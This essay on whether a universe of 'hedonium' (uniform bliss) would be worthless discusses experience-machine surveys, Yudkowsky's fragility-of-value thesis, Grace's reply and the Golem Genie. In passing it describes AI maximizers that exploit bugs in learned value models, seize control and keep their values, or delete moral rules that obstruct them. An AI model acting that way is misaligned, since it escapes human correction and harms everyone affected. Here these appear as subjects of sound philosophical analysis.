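Those who deny that we value anything besides happiness can point to the confusions in people's answers. In Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario, 34% of those who refused had rejected part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. He attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, including those of people who found the machine scary or unnatural, although its unnaturalness may be a good reason to refuse it. If we exclude all of these answers, about 37 refusals are left against 13 acceptances, so 74% of the remaining students still refused. This calculation assumes that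 people's stated reasons were their real ones, and Weijers warns that the real causes may be unconscious.

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that even the refusals come from a desire for pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires. This is partly plausible. The thought of plugging in is upsetting, and people often avoid brief unpleasantness even when enduring it would benefit them, as when they put off going to the dentist. But to explain every refusal this way, Silverstein needs psychological hedonism to be true, and people who refuse a more pleasant life look like counterexamples to it. He can still say that they unconsciously pursue pleasure, but he would need evidence for this besides the theory itself.

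Our judgments about two lives that feel exactly the same are harder for a hedonist to explain, because nobody has to plug in or give up any pleasure. The philosopher Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, asks us to compare two such lives. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries. In the other, a machine produces the same experiences. Most people think the real life is better.

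Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend classical utilitarianism, replied in 2014 that moral judgment distorts this comparison. We may admire the novelist and scientist for contributing something to the world, which the person in the machine doesn't do, and mistake our admiration for a belief that the real life is better for the person who lives it. Rowland told people to ignore everyone else's interests, and most of those who chose reality said it mattered in itself. This makes the moral explanation less likely, though people don't always manage to follow such instructions.

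Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, takes the other approach. He grants that people have whatever intuitions would be most inconvenient for hedonism, and tries to explain how they could have them even if only pleasure and pain mattered. On his account, we correctly think of pleasure as good in itself. We then notice that other things, such as friendship and achievement, regularly go with it, and we come to think of them as good in themselves too. We make this mistake only about things that meet three conditions:

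- They tend to bring people in general more pleasure than pain.
- They are not means to something else by definition, as money and medicine are.
- They are not activities that people usually do for some further end, as they bathe to get clean.

The last two conditions are meant to avoid a problem with an older explanation. John Stuart Mill suggested that we come to desire virtue for its own sake because we associate it with pleasure. Nelson notes that if association were enough, we would also think that a man who had more money throughout his life was better off, even if it never brought him extra pleasure or anything else of value. Nelson is confident that most people wouldn't think so, and his conditions exclude money but not discovery or friendship.

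The habit Nelson describes could also be useful. Someone who sees friends only for pleasure may be poor company and end up with fewer friends, whereas someone who cares about friends for their own sake may get more pleasure. If so, we would expect people to keep valuing friendship even when a philosopher stipulates that it will bring no extra pleasure.

### What the reply can establish

Nelson argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about what is good in itself while another explanation of them works equally well. He doesn't claim to have shown that his explanation is true. His argument gives us a reason to suspend judgment about whether discovery is good in itself, but not to accept hedonism. He needs a further argument for hedonism, and he offers its simplicity as a tiebreaker.

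His explanation is also speculative, as he acknowledges. It fits the familiar examples well, but we would expect that of a list of exceptions chosen with those examples in mind. A stronger test would be to find things philosophers haven't discussed that meet his three conditions, and see whether people value them for their own sake.

One can also use Nelson's method against pleasure. A defender of the desire theory could say that we think pleasure is good in itself only because we so often want it. A sceptic could say that evolution gave us all our intuitions about well-being for reasons unrelated to their truth. Nelson replies that his case starts from the more modest idea that things like health and rewarding relationships usually make our lives better, whatever the ultimate reason, and never relies on an intuition that pleasure is good in itself. He admits that the sceptic's objection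 is harder to answer, since it would undermine the modest idea too. He responds with the principle that when something seems true, we have some justification for believing it unless we have reason to doubt it. But discovery and friendship also seem good in themselves to many people, so he has to explain why those impressions should count for less. The nature of pleasure itself, which Pearce and Yudkowsky dispute, may give the hedonist a better argument.

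None of this matters very much for the claim about human values. If Nelson is right, people do value friendship and discovery for their own sakes, but are mistaken to do so. He could agree that hedonium would lack most of what humans value, and add that human values are a poor guide to what is good. The status quo explanation threatens the claim more, because it implies that people never valued reality. But it doesn't explain why Rowland's respondents chose reality for a stranger who had spent equal time in both places.

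### Choosing for oneself and judging a universe

These surveys were about what people would choose for themselves or what would be best for Boris, not about hedonium or what should fill the universe. Nelson separates prudential hedonism, a view about what is good for a person, from ethical hedonism, a view about what has moral value. Someone can accept either without the other. For example, you might think that only pleasure could benefit Boris, and also that a universe with science in it is better than one without, even if nobody in it is better off.

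In some ways the surveys probably understate how many people would object to hedonium. Weijers's machine offered an "unpredictable rollercoaster ride" of experiences, with goals, setbacks and grief. People who would accept that might still refuse a single unchanging feeling. The thought experiment in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* is closer to hedonium, since its machine gives maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life. But the essay uses it to persuade readers and has no figures on how many refuse.

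In other ways the surveys may overstate the objection. The person who refuses a machine has friends and plans to lose, but a unit of hedonium never had any. A scientist on Stock's pill may also believe that she has discovered something when she hasn't, whereas hedonium can't be deceived if it has no beliefs. If people refuse the machine because they dislike deception, their refusals are weak evidence about the value of hedonium.

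The moral explanation that de Lazari-Radek and Singer gave for our intuitions would also no longer apply in a universe where every mind is already in perfect bliss. A real life may seem better than a simulated one because the person living it can help others, but in that universe nobody needs help. A utilitarian who refuses the machine today to do good outside it would have no such reason there.

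People can also choose differently for themselves than they would for others. Löhr notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently, and Weijers's students were more willing to choose it for a stranger than for themselves. Bias might affect our own choices more, or we might care more about protecting our own plans than a stranger's.

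Yudkowsky, at least, was judging how well a whole civilization has done, not only his own life. He objects to holodecks because they are not where he is trying to steer the future, and he calls turning into a pleasure centre in a vat a waste of humanity's potential. But these are one man's judgments, and by calling the bliss a waste he compares it with what humanity could have had instead. Someone else might refuse a lifetime on Stock's pill and still be glad to learn that a distant, otherwise empty galaxy was full of bliss, as long as nobody had given up science to fill it.

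## The best moment replayed forever: whether losing one value loses everything

Someone can value discovery and friendship and still think that a galaxy full of bliss would be worth something. Yudkowsky takes a harsher view in *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He hopes for a future full of beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks a future that loses its connection to human values will almost certainly be dull.

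His main example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, by which he means our desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time.

The essay describes two other minds, each missing a different value. One seeks the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything outside it, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it hasn't. The other cares about everything except experience. It makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such an agent is possible. He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless ("A single blow and all value shatters"), though other losses would do less damage.

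The agent without experience is the best example of a loss that destroys all value. A hedonist would agree that its future is worthless, because nobody in it feels anything. But in the replayed future, somebody is enjoying every moment. Yudkowsky calls the future of false discoveries dull and repetitive, and a dull future can fall far short of the best one without being worth nothing. So we could accept that losing consciousness would destroy all value and deny that losing variety would. Yudkowsky doesn't argue separately for variety in the essay. He says a full defence would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts, and that he is only stating the conclusion.

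### What is wrong with repetition

One of those earlier posts, *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities Yudkowsky would most want to preserve. He says that losing any one of them would lose "most of the expected value" of the future, which is a weaker claim than saying it would lose all of it.

The mind that replays its best moment isn't bored, so Yudkowsky's objection can't be that it suffers. The philosopher Bernard Williams, by contrast, argued that eternal life would inevitably become intolerably boring for a human, a claim that *Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* disputes. A hedonist could answer Williams by removing the capacity for boredom. But for Yudkowsky, removing it would ruin the future, because he thinks people want new experiences for their own sake and not only to escape an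 unpleasant feeling.

Yudkowsky also has to explain which repetitions are bad. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their mind when they see new evidence. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever does seem bad, and it wouldn't help if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. He proposes exempting very basic processes, such as breathing, and very general ones, such as thinking. An activity between those extremes would count as new if we learned something from it.

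A small change to this definition could have large effects. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find a game fresh whenever the pixels change shade. They would consider their civilization varied, while we would see them doing the same thing forever. Aliens who didn't mind repetition at all might "collapse themselves into orgasmium". On this account, a civilization might choose hedonium if it liked pleasure and didn't mind sameness.

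In a comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car or partner, they want it for status, not because they expect to learn anything. Another reader contrasted people who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the newest *Final Fantasy*. A third pointed out that interest can recover, so eating strawberries every six months needn't keep getting less enjoyable.

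None of them had data, but they give reason to doubt that most people want a steady supply of new insights. There is still little reason to doubt that people would dislike the replayed moment, because someone who plays *Mario Kart* every day has different races, and someone who wins in the same way every year has different years. Another reader said that such people would find life unbearable if it came close to the sameness of a single game level. At least one commenter on the post disagreed even about the extreme case, and saw no reason not to become orgasmium once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

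### Why an optimizer would repeat itself

Yudkowsky thinks that most powerful agents would end up repeating themselves, whatever their goals. An agent that doesn't know the best way to get what it wants has to choose between exploring (trying something new) and exploiting (using the best method it has found). It makes sense to explore early, because the agent can use what it learns for a long time. Later it has less left to discover and less time to benefit, so it should explore less.

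A simple model shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose an agent has *N* turns. On each turn it can try a new experience, whose value is a random number between 0 and 1, or repeat the best one so far. If it tries *k* experiences and then repeats the best for the rest of its turns, its expected total is

*k*/2 + (*N* − *k*) × *k*/(*k* + 1).

With a million turns, the agent's best plan is to try about 1,400 experiences and then repeat one of them more than 998,000 times. With a trillion turns, it should try about 1.4 million, which takes only 0.00014% of its time. So with a longer future, the agent explores more in total but spends a smaller share of its time exploring.

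The agent in this model has no reason to vary its experiences except to find a better one. Humans, in Yudkowsky's view, also dislike sameness itself. Exploring helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and they evolved this dislike rather than an ability to calculate when exploring would be useful. So we still dislike sameness when there is nothing useful left to find.

Suppose the agent shares that dislike, and counts each repetition of an experience as worth half as much as the one before. If the first experience is worth 1, repeating it forever gives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. This agent will keep looking for new experiences as long as it can find good ones.

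But it still gives the replayed moment a value of up to 2, not 0. Disliking repetition can explain why a billion years of replay would add almost nothing to the first hour, but not why the first hour would be worthless. The case of the genie addresses the further question of whether blissful copies in separate minds should count like repetitions in one mind.

### What fragility means

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discusses the fragility thesis in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The familiar version, the fragility of human value, is about extreme optimization for values slightly different from ours. The same reasoning applies to any agents, and it implies that when two of them have even slightly different values, each will find little worth in a future the other has intensely optimized.

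Whether the two agents would still have different values after careful reflection is a separate question. Two people who disagree now might converge after enough thought, and then they would want the same future even if value is fragile. Or they might always differ a little and still like each other's ideal futures, in which case value wouldn't be fragile between them. To conclude that most people would be dismayed by one another's ideal futures, we would have to assume both that value is fragile and that reflection leaves people with different values.

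Carlsmith points out that some of his friends have no objection to repeating the best experiences or to living in experience machines. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, and these friends would keep their views on reflection, they are "effectively, paperclippers relative to him". They might change their minds if people's values would widely converge on reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He expects many people's ideal futures to be much better than paperclips. His friends' values are also human values, which is a problem for anyone who claims that hedonium is worthless by human values in general.

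The word "extreme" matters in these definitions because today, someone who cared only about our pleasure would usually give us variety as well, since most pleasures fade when we repeat them. The best holiday for a pleasure-seeker might also suit a lover of art or friendship. But a civilization that could redesign minds could stop pleasures from fading, and variety would then use resources without adding pleasure. If a given amount of matter could support either 7 units of pleasure in a varied life or 10 units in hedonium, a pleasure maximizer would give up all the variety for 43% more pleasure.

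This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people optimize for it. Carlsmith sketches an argument that the problem is general. Slightly wrong values may agree with the right ones across familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger set, where the agreement can break down. The option that scores highest on the wrong values may then be no better, on the right ones, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to us.

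Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, since it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. It also can't show that hedonium is worthless to a pluralist who counts pleasure as a good, because a pleasure maximizer's favourite universe has as much pleasure as possible. The argument does give us reason to expect very little friendship or discovery there, but we still have to decide how much an enormous amount of one good is worth without the others.

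### What paperclips add to the picture

The comparison with paperclips brings in several assumptions that have little to do with slightly wrong values:

- The maximizer's goal never gets easier to satisfy. A million more galaxies are worth a million times more paperclips to it, whereas an agent that wanted just one paperclip could leave the stars alone.
- It cares about the whole future and all of space. An agent with a deadline next Tuesday would have little use for distant galaxies.
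- It has only one goal, so no other concern can limit how far it goes.
- It makes the same object over and over, which makes its universe sound boring as well as worthless. But the two can come apart. A universe filled with the endlessly varying digits of pi would be no better than paperclips.
- Its goal has nothing to do with human values. Even an agent that pursued paperclips half-heartedly would produce little that we care about, so we don't need fragility to explain why its future is bad.

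A classical utilitarian who wanted to fill the universe with hedonium would resemble the paperclip maximizer in most of these ways, but not the last, because most people value pleasure. If we call hedonism "slightly wrong", we have to explain why a small error would be so bad for the fragility argument to work. But if hedonism leaves out nearly everything important, it is a large error, and hedonium can't illustrate the danger of small ones.

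### Adding values and multiplying them

Whether hedonium is about as bad as paperclips depends on how we combine different goods. Suppose there are only three goods, pleasure, variety and contact with reality, and we give each an invented score from 0 to 1. A real pluralist would have a longer list.

| Future | Pleasure | Variety | Contact with reality | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
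| Hedonium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rich future | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average represents an additive view, on which hedonium is worth about 40% as much as the rich future and far more than paperclips. The product represents a conjunctive view, on which hedonium and paperclips are equally worthless. The two views agree about which future is best and what hedonium lacks, and disagree only about how that lack affects the value of the remaining pleasure.

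The result changes again if we remove the upper limit on pleasure. A universe of hedonium might contain a thousand times as much pleasure as the rich future, and pluralists don't have to treat the extra as worthless. The rich future's scores add up to 2.4. If the other scores stay the same, an additive pluralist should therefore prefer hedonium once its pleasure score passes 2.4, about three and a half times the rich future's 0.7. If we multiply the scores instead, hedonium stays at 0 however much pleasure it has.

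A pluralist might object that variety and contact with reality should have no upper limit either. But removing the limit doesn't guarantee a varied future. If each good counts separately and never loses value as we get more of it, the earlier argument for tiling applies to additive pluralists too. They could end up filling the universe with a single good, perhaps pleasure or friendship.

An additive pluralist has reason to prefer a mixture only if each good has diminishing returns, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose the value of each good is the square root of the resources we spend on it, and we have 100 units of resources. Spending them all on pleasure gives a value of 10, while dividing them equally among the three goods gives about 17.3. The mixture is better, but pleasure alone still has 58% of the mixture's value. So people's preference for a mixture doesn't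 show that they think any one good is worthless without the others. Yudkowsky needs that stronger claim, but most of his examples support only the preference for a mixture.

Yudkowsky stated the conjunctive view more directly in the fragility thesis of *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). He wrote that getting a goal system 90% right doesn't give you 90% of the value, and compared this to misdialling a phone number. The comparison doesn't give us a reason to hold a conjunctive view. Nine correct digits out of ten are useless for making a call, but nine tenths of a good meal is still worth eating, and we need to know which of these the future is more like.

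The strict product also implies that a universe of uniform agony would be no worse than a universe of paperclips, which hardly anyone would accept. The agony universe has a pleasure score of −1 and the same zeros for variety and contact with reality, so its product is 0. A defender of the conjunctive view could count pain separately, as something bad whatever else is missing, but would then have to explain why monotonous pain matters a great deal when monotonous pleasure doesn't matter at all.

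Ordinary cases are also awkward for the strict view. A person with severe dementia may hear the same song every afternoon with the same delight and forget it by evening. She learns nothing from the song, but most of us would be sorry if someone switched it off. One could reply that the conjunctive view applies only to whole futures, not to single moments or lives. A civilization might need variety to be worth anything even if an afternoon doesn't. That reply is consistent, but it implies that something good in small amounts becomes worthless when a universe consists of nothing else.

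A softer conjunctive view avoids some of these problems by never letting a score fall to exactly 0. If variety and contact with reality each score 0.01 in hedonium, and pleasure scores 1, the product is 0.0001, which is close enough to paperclips for most purposes. But if pleasure has no upper limit, its score could be a million, which would raise the product to 100, far above the rich future's 0.5. A pluralist who wants to rank hedonium near paperclips, however much of it there is, must either limit what pleasure can contribute or insist that hedonium entirely lacks some other essential good.

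### A product of many factors

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop the idea of multiplying values in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product is only 1/2^*N*.

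With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, although the top 0.1% score at least 0.48. In one example with six factors, five are between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth is 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. A future could therefore do well in nearly every respect and still lose most of its possible value.

The model illustrates fragility more clearly than the phone number does, because it gives partial success some value. It doesn't show that value is a product. Forethought supports the model by pointing to personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as we would expect if several factors multiplied together. But wealth depends on causes that strengthen one another, as when education makes a good opportunity more profitable. It doesn't follow that the things we value for their own sake combine in the same way.

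Another of their examples is a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. One such problem can bring a life much closer to the median than to the best lives today, which supports the idea that a single flaw can greatly reduce a life's value. But pain and depression are bad in themselves, whereas hedonium's flaw is that it lacks good things. And a life near today's median is still worth a good deal, so the example doesn't support the claim that one flaw leaves nothing of value.

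Multiplication doesn't always favour the pluralist either. Total utilitarianism is also multiplicative, as Forethought notes, since it assigns almost no value to a huge population of the wrong kind of being. A hedonist can calculate a future's value by multiplying the number of minds by how long they last and how much pleasure they feel at each moment. Hedonium could do well on all three. The hedonist and the conjunctive pluralist can therefore both multiply, but disagree about whether to include variety and contact with reality as factors.

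MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, consider nearly the same future, one of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. They write that one might think such a future had lost almost everything of value, on a theory that lists several goods. They don't say whether that theory is true, and they also consider what a rich future would lose if only conscious experience mattered.

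They also measure value by the gambles that someone who holds a view would accept. The strict product is very demanding by that test, because it requires trading certain hedonium for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Anyone who would refuse that trade gives the bliss some value.

### Whether small errors are so costly

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility thesis in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). She points out that the usual examples involve someone trying to write down human values and forgetting one, such as boredom or consciousness. A machine that learned values from many examples would probably make different mistakes. In her analogy, someone writing a description of a face might forget the nostrils, but a system trained on pictures of faces usually produces something that looks very much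 like a face. Learned values might likewise be a little off in many ways without leaving any out.

Her comparison weakens the inference from Yudkowsky's three minds to small errors in general. Carlsmith agrees that these minds are only "slightly different" from us in rather specific ways. But Yudkowsky also makes the broader claim in a passage Carlsmith quotes, saying that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. The missing-value cases can't establish the broader claim, since changing one byte may be very different from removing boredom.

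One reader replied to Grace that a maximizer would look for bugs in its model of human morality and exploit them. Hibbard's smile recognizer had the same problem. This limits the comparison with faces, because a system that produces typical faces isn't searching for the image that scores highest. Grace's argument is therefore more convincing for an AI that imitates good examples than for one that pushes a learned score as high as it can.

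Grace also objects to Yudkowsky's assumption that the mind with the missing value quickly takes control and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could notice and correct problems, as they already use laws and social pressure to restrain companies and each other. The outcome would depend on whether people corrected the problems faster than AI's influence grew. Even if some errors became permanent, Grace thinks the result might be a "wondrous utopia" that merely fell short of the best one imaginable.

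This is a good answer to the claim that we must get every detail right in advance, but it depends on somebody being around who still wants the missing value. *Value is Fragile* replies that once the physical representation of a value is gone, nothing is left to want it back. People would still complain while a world was slowly losing variety, but no one would once the universe had finished turning into hedonium.

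Grace's objections mostly concern how likely we are to lose something important by mistake. They are less relevant to what hedonium would be worth, because hedonium does leave out several goods. A hedonist would leave them out deliberately and think it a mistake to put them back.

### Whether curiosity would survive

Another objection is that an AI would seek variety even if nobody gave it that value. Almost any agent needs to learn about the world, and one that kept repeating itself would miss better ways to achieve its goals. So perhaps curiosity and boredom are useful to every intelligent mind, and we needn't worry about an AI that lacks them.

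Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that an agent with no interest in finding things out would do badly, but argue that it doesn't need to enjoy discovery. It can estimate how useful information is likely to be and investigate when the benefit justifies the time and resources. It would also look into odd things with no obvious use, because experience would teach it that they sometimes matter. It would check a strange squawk from the bathroom, and might glance at a discoloured patch of ground.

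They illustrate what happens next with a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might use up a whole galaxy over a million years trying every plausible kind without repeating any. When further improvements became too small to matter, it would turn the other galaxies into its favourite cheesecake and eat that forever. It would understand that humans found this boring but have no reason to care.

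The objection could still succeed if training gave AI systems a love of discovery for its own sake, as evolution gave us. A commenter on an earlier post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, expects curiosity to emerge in trained systems wherever it helps them earn more reward. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake. They think a system might later replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. But a system that valued discovery for its own sake would count that as a loss, for the same reason that their imagined maximizer of titanium cubes would refuse to switch to pursuing happiness. So whether curiosity survived would depend on what training had produced, and its usefulness alone can't guarantee that it would.

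Useful exploration could also create more variety than the word "tiling" suggests. Someone trying to make the best possible hedonium might have to create many kinds of blissful mind to find out which felt best. If that search used one galaxy out of a billion, it could produce a far greater range of pleasures than humanity has ever had. But it might produce none, because abstract reasoning can be more efficient than trial and error, as *In Praise of Boredom* points out.

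If the search did involve real experiences, hedonium's score for variety would depend on whether we measured varied experience by its share of the whole or by its total amount. The varied part would be about a billionth of the whole, so it would hardly matter to a pluralist who wanted most lives to be varied. But it could still contain more varied experience than all of human history, so a pluralist who cares about the amount can't give such a universe a 0 for variety, even though nearly all of it consists of one moment repeated.

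## The genie that copies one blissful mind: whether a uniform universe is worthless

Muehlhauser and Helm ask us to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will come back in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce whatever it gets throughout the universe until the end of time, and nobody can change the order. If we have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that somebody mentions. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. A golem told to polish a dish might keep going until the dish was as thin as paper.

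The genie is powerful enough to use methods nobody expected, and it follows orders without the common sense people would apply. If we order it to follow hedonistic utilitarianism, it gathers all available resources and fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind. Each copy endlessly repeats the most pleasurable experience possible.

Most people find this picture repellent, but several of its features could explain why. The minds are tiny and identical, each one repeats itself, and the genie had to destroy whatever was there before.

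### What the recoil is evidence of

Muehlhauser and Helm then describe what a machine programmed to maximize pleasure might do under different definitions of the word. It might alter our brains so that we got the greatest possible pleasure from lying motionless on the ground. If "pleasure" meant any reward signal, it might build trillions of tiny minds, each running its signal up to the highest number it could. They conclude that our negative reaction to such worlds "suggests that pleasure is not the only thing we value".

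Muehlhauser and Helm put other theories through the same test. A machine told to minimize human suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly. A machine told to satisfy human desires would have trouble satisfying our current ones, because each person's desires are inconsistent and two people can want the same prize. It might do better by rewiring us all to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Moral rules can conflict with one another, and a machine could delete rules that got in its way or build other machines without them. Muehlhauser and Helm don't claim to have shown that every theory fails, and they list more than a dozen untried ones for readers to test.

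Since every theory they try fails, the test can't show that hedonism is further from the truth than its rivals. A reconstruction of the argument published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, presents the genie's universes as counterexamples of the kind philosophers have always used against one another. Its author wonders whether a theory must really give acceptable results in every possible world. One reason to think so is that a powerful enough machine might eventually bring about any physically possible world, so no counterexample would be too far-fetched to matter. This is a good reason to be careful about what we tell a machine to do, but it won't persuade hedonists that the universe of bliss is a counterexample, because they don't think it is a bad result.

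The inference is stronger as a claim about what people value. Someone who wanted only pleasure for the universe should be delighted with the genie's work, and most of us aren't. But the examples leading up to the conclusion give us other reasons to recoil. The people lying on the ground never agreed to have their brains altered, and the minds with high reward signals may feel no pleasure at all. Status quo bias could strengthen that reaction, since the genie replaces everything we know.

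Most of these reasons no longer apply if all life died out long ago from natural causes, and the genie can either leave the universe dead or fill it with its blissful copies. I know of no survey on this version, but I would be surprised if people found filling the dead universe as repellent as the original case.

*Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) applies a similar test to the claim that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. According to the paper, our revulsion is evidence against theories that imply this conclusion only if every instance of it seems repugnant, and some instances don't. By the same standard, a universe of nothing but pleasure would have to repel us even when the genie had destroyed nothing to make it for our revulsion to count as evidence. The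 standard may be too strict, because one clear case can be enough to refute a general claim. But if we recoil only when there is something to lose, we are probably reacting to the loss.

The psychology experiments that Muehlhauser and Helm survey give another reason for caution, because they suggest that we can recoil from the genie's universe and be wrong about why. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's photographs they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Very few noticed the switch. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although they had picked a woman who looked solemn. In other experiments, people's moral judgments varied with whether there was fresh bread nearby or whether they felt clean. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves use these results to show that human values are hard to specify.

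They recommend building machines around the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected on their desires. By that standard, our first reaction to hedonium matters only if we would still have it after reflection. The utilitarian thinks we would change our minds if we could imagine the joy properly.

### Numbers nobody can imagine

A single star could support 10^25 minds, according to the estimate given earlier. Nobody can picture that many people enjoying themselves, and someone who tries may picture only a crowded stadium. If our revulsion depends on comparing a stadium's worth of joy with all of human civilization, we have badly underestimated the joy.

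Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, calls people who argue this way "Large Number Sceptics". One of them is the philosopher John Broome, who writes that tens of billions of people are already "beyond intuition". The sceptics distrust our intuitions only when we have to weigh a difference in number against a difference of another kind. We can still know that seven billion mild pains are worse than a hundred thousand without imagining either, because more pain is worse if nothing else changes.

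Pummer compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with a minute of mild hangnail pain for each of a vast number of people. Many of us feel that no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. Pummer grants that we can't imagine billions of years of hangnail pain, but argues that we can work out how we would react if we could. We start with four years of hangnail pain, which seems less bad than the torture, and then try 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years. If our judgment would reverse at some number, we should become less confident as we approached it, but many of us don't become less confident at all. He concludes that people with this pattern of intuitions have a reason to think that no number of hangnails would be worse.

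His method gives two results for hedonium. We can first compare one blissful mind with one paperclip, each in an otherwise empty galaxy. Anyone who thinks the mind is even slightly better will be no less sure of it when there are two minds, or 128. We can then compare the mind with a town of a thousand people who have friends, work and projects. Someone who prefers the town may still prefer it as the number of blissful minds keeps doubling. Someone with both preferences should extrapolate to ranking the town above any amount of hedonium, and hedonium above paperclips. The critic can then keep the intuition despite the sceptic's attack, but it doesn't support the claim that hedonium is worthless.

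The extrapolation is open to doubt, because a slow change in confidence would be hard to notice. Going from 4 years to 128 takes five doublings. If each one lowered our confidence by half a percentage point, we would lose only 2.5 points, and we might well report that nothing had changed. Going from one mind to 10^25 takes about 83 doublings, which at the same rate would lower our confidence by more than 40 points. Five doublings are therefore a weak basis for predicting what we would think after 83, though this doesn't show that we would change our minds.

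Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the sceptics' case unconvincing, after considering evidence that people respond less and less to each additional life lost or saved. The utilitarian can't rely too heavily on the sceptics anyway, because if nobody can imagine 10^25 joyful minds, nobody can tell by imagining them that they would be wonderful. The utilitarian has to argue from the principle that more joy is better, which is easy to apply when only the number of joyful minds changes but disputed when we give up friendship and discovery to get more joy.

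A critic can also avoid the problem of size by making a claim about a single unit. One paperclip is worth nothing for its own sake, so we know that a trillion are worthless without having to imagine them. If one looping mind were equally worthless, it wouldn't matter how many the genie made. But the critic must then say that the first blissful mind in an empty galaxy adds nothing, which is much harder to believe than that a galaxy of such minds would be a poor replacement for ours.

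### From the outside and from the inside

The utilitarian also answers that we are judging the genie's universe from the outside. We picture rows of identical little machines, and they look bleak, but a scan of somebody's brain at the happiest moment of her life doesn't look like much either. Carlsmith, who also opposes people who denigrate hedonium, describes it as "optimized but not-obviously-appetizing pleasure". Whoever felt that pleasure wouldn't find it unappetizing or dull.

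But the inhabitants aren't good judges of the comparison, because they have known only bliss and can't tell us whether they would rather have had friends as well. We know what hedonium lacks, but we can't feel its bliss. Carlsmith doesn't think our conviction that pleasure is good has an especially trustworthy source, although he grants that it is unusually strong.

A recent defence of hedonium begins with a man called Jack, who must choose between two distant piles of money. He wants the most money, so he takes the larger pile, but it turns out to contain $1 bills while the smaller one contains $100 bills. On this account, we make the same mistake when we reject hedonium, because we use humanity and variety as guides to what we really want, which is positive "valence". They have always gone together with it in the past. A moment's valence measures how much we would like to live it again.

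The first comparison is between us and a smarter, happier species that might descend from us in a million years. We would care about these descendants' happiness, so happy beings don't have to be human for their happiness to matter. In the second comparison, you can spend five seconds at a beach and five at a waterfall, or all ten at the beach, and every second is equally good. The first option may seem better. The defender suggests that we imagine a little extra excitement at the change of scene, even though it is already included in how good each second is. If you forgot each second as it passed, the preference should disappear.

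The third comparison is between the fairly happy life of a middle-class American, with many varied experiences, and an equally long life spent in a chair, staring at a blank wall, with the greatest possible valence at every moment. Leaving aside any good the American might do for others, the defender prefers the chair and says that it offers fulfilment itself instead of the usual signs of it. The last step replaces the person in the chair with a simulated mind in a universe of similar minds.

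The comparison between the beach and the waterfall is fair. People do imagine extra pleasure in the more varied option, and some of our dislike of hedonium probably comes from imagining how restless we would get. The wall is less convincing, because it relies on how valence was defined. How much we want each moment doesn't settle how much we want a life composed of such moments. I might choose to relive the last minute of my favourite song before any other minute of my life, without wanting a life made up of that minute.

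The defender also argues that a preference about combinations of experiences has nothing to depend on. If a complete description of everyone's experiences is a complete description of the world, then any reason for preferring one world to another must be somewhere in that description. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a complete list of experiences also tells us whether they are all alike, and someone who prefers a varied list needs no further information. Similarly, a complete list of a melody's notes tells us which notes repeat, and how much we like the melody need not be the sum of how much we like each note.

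### Haydn and the oyster

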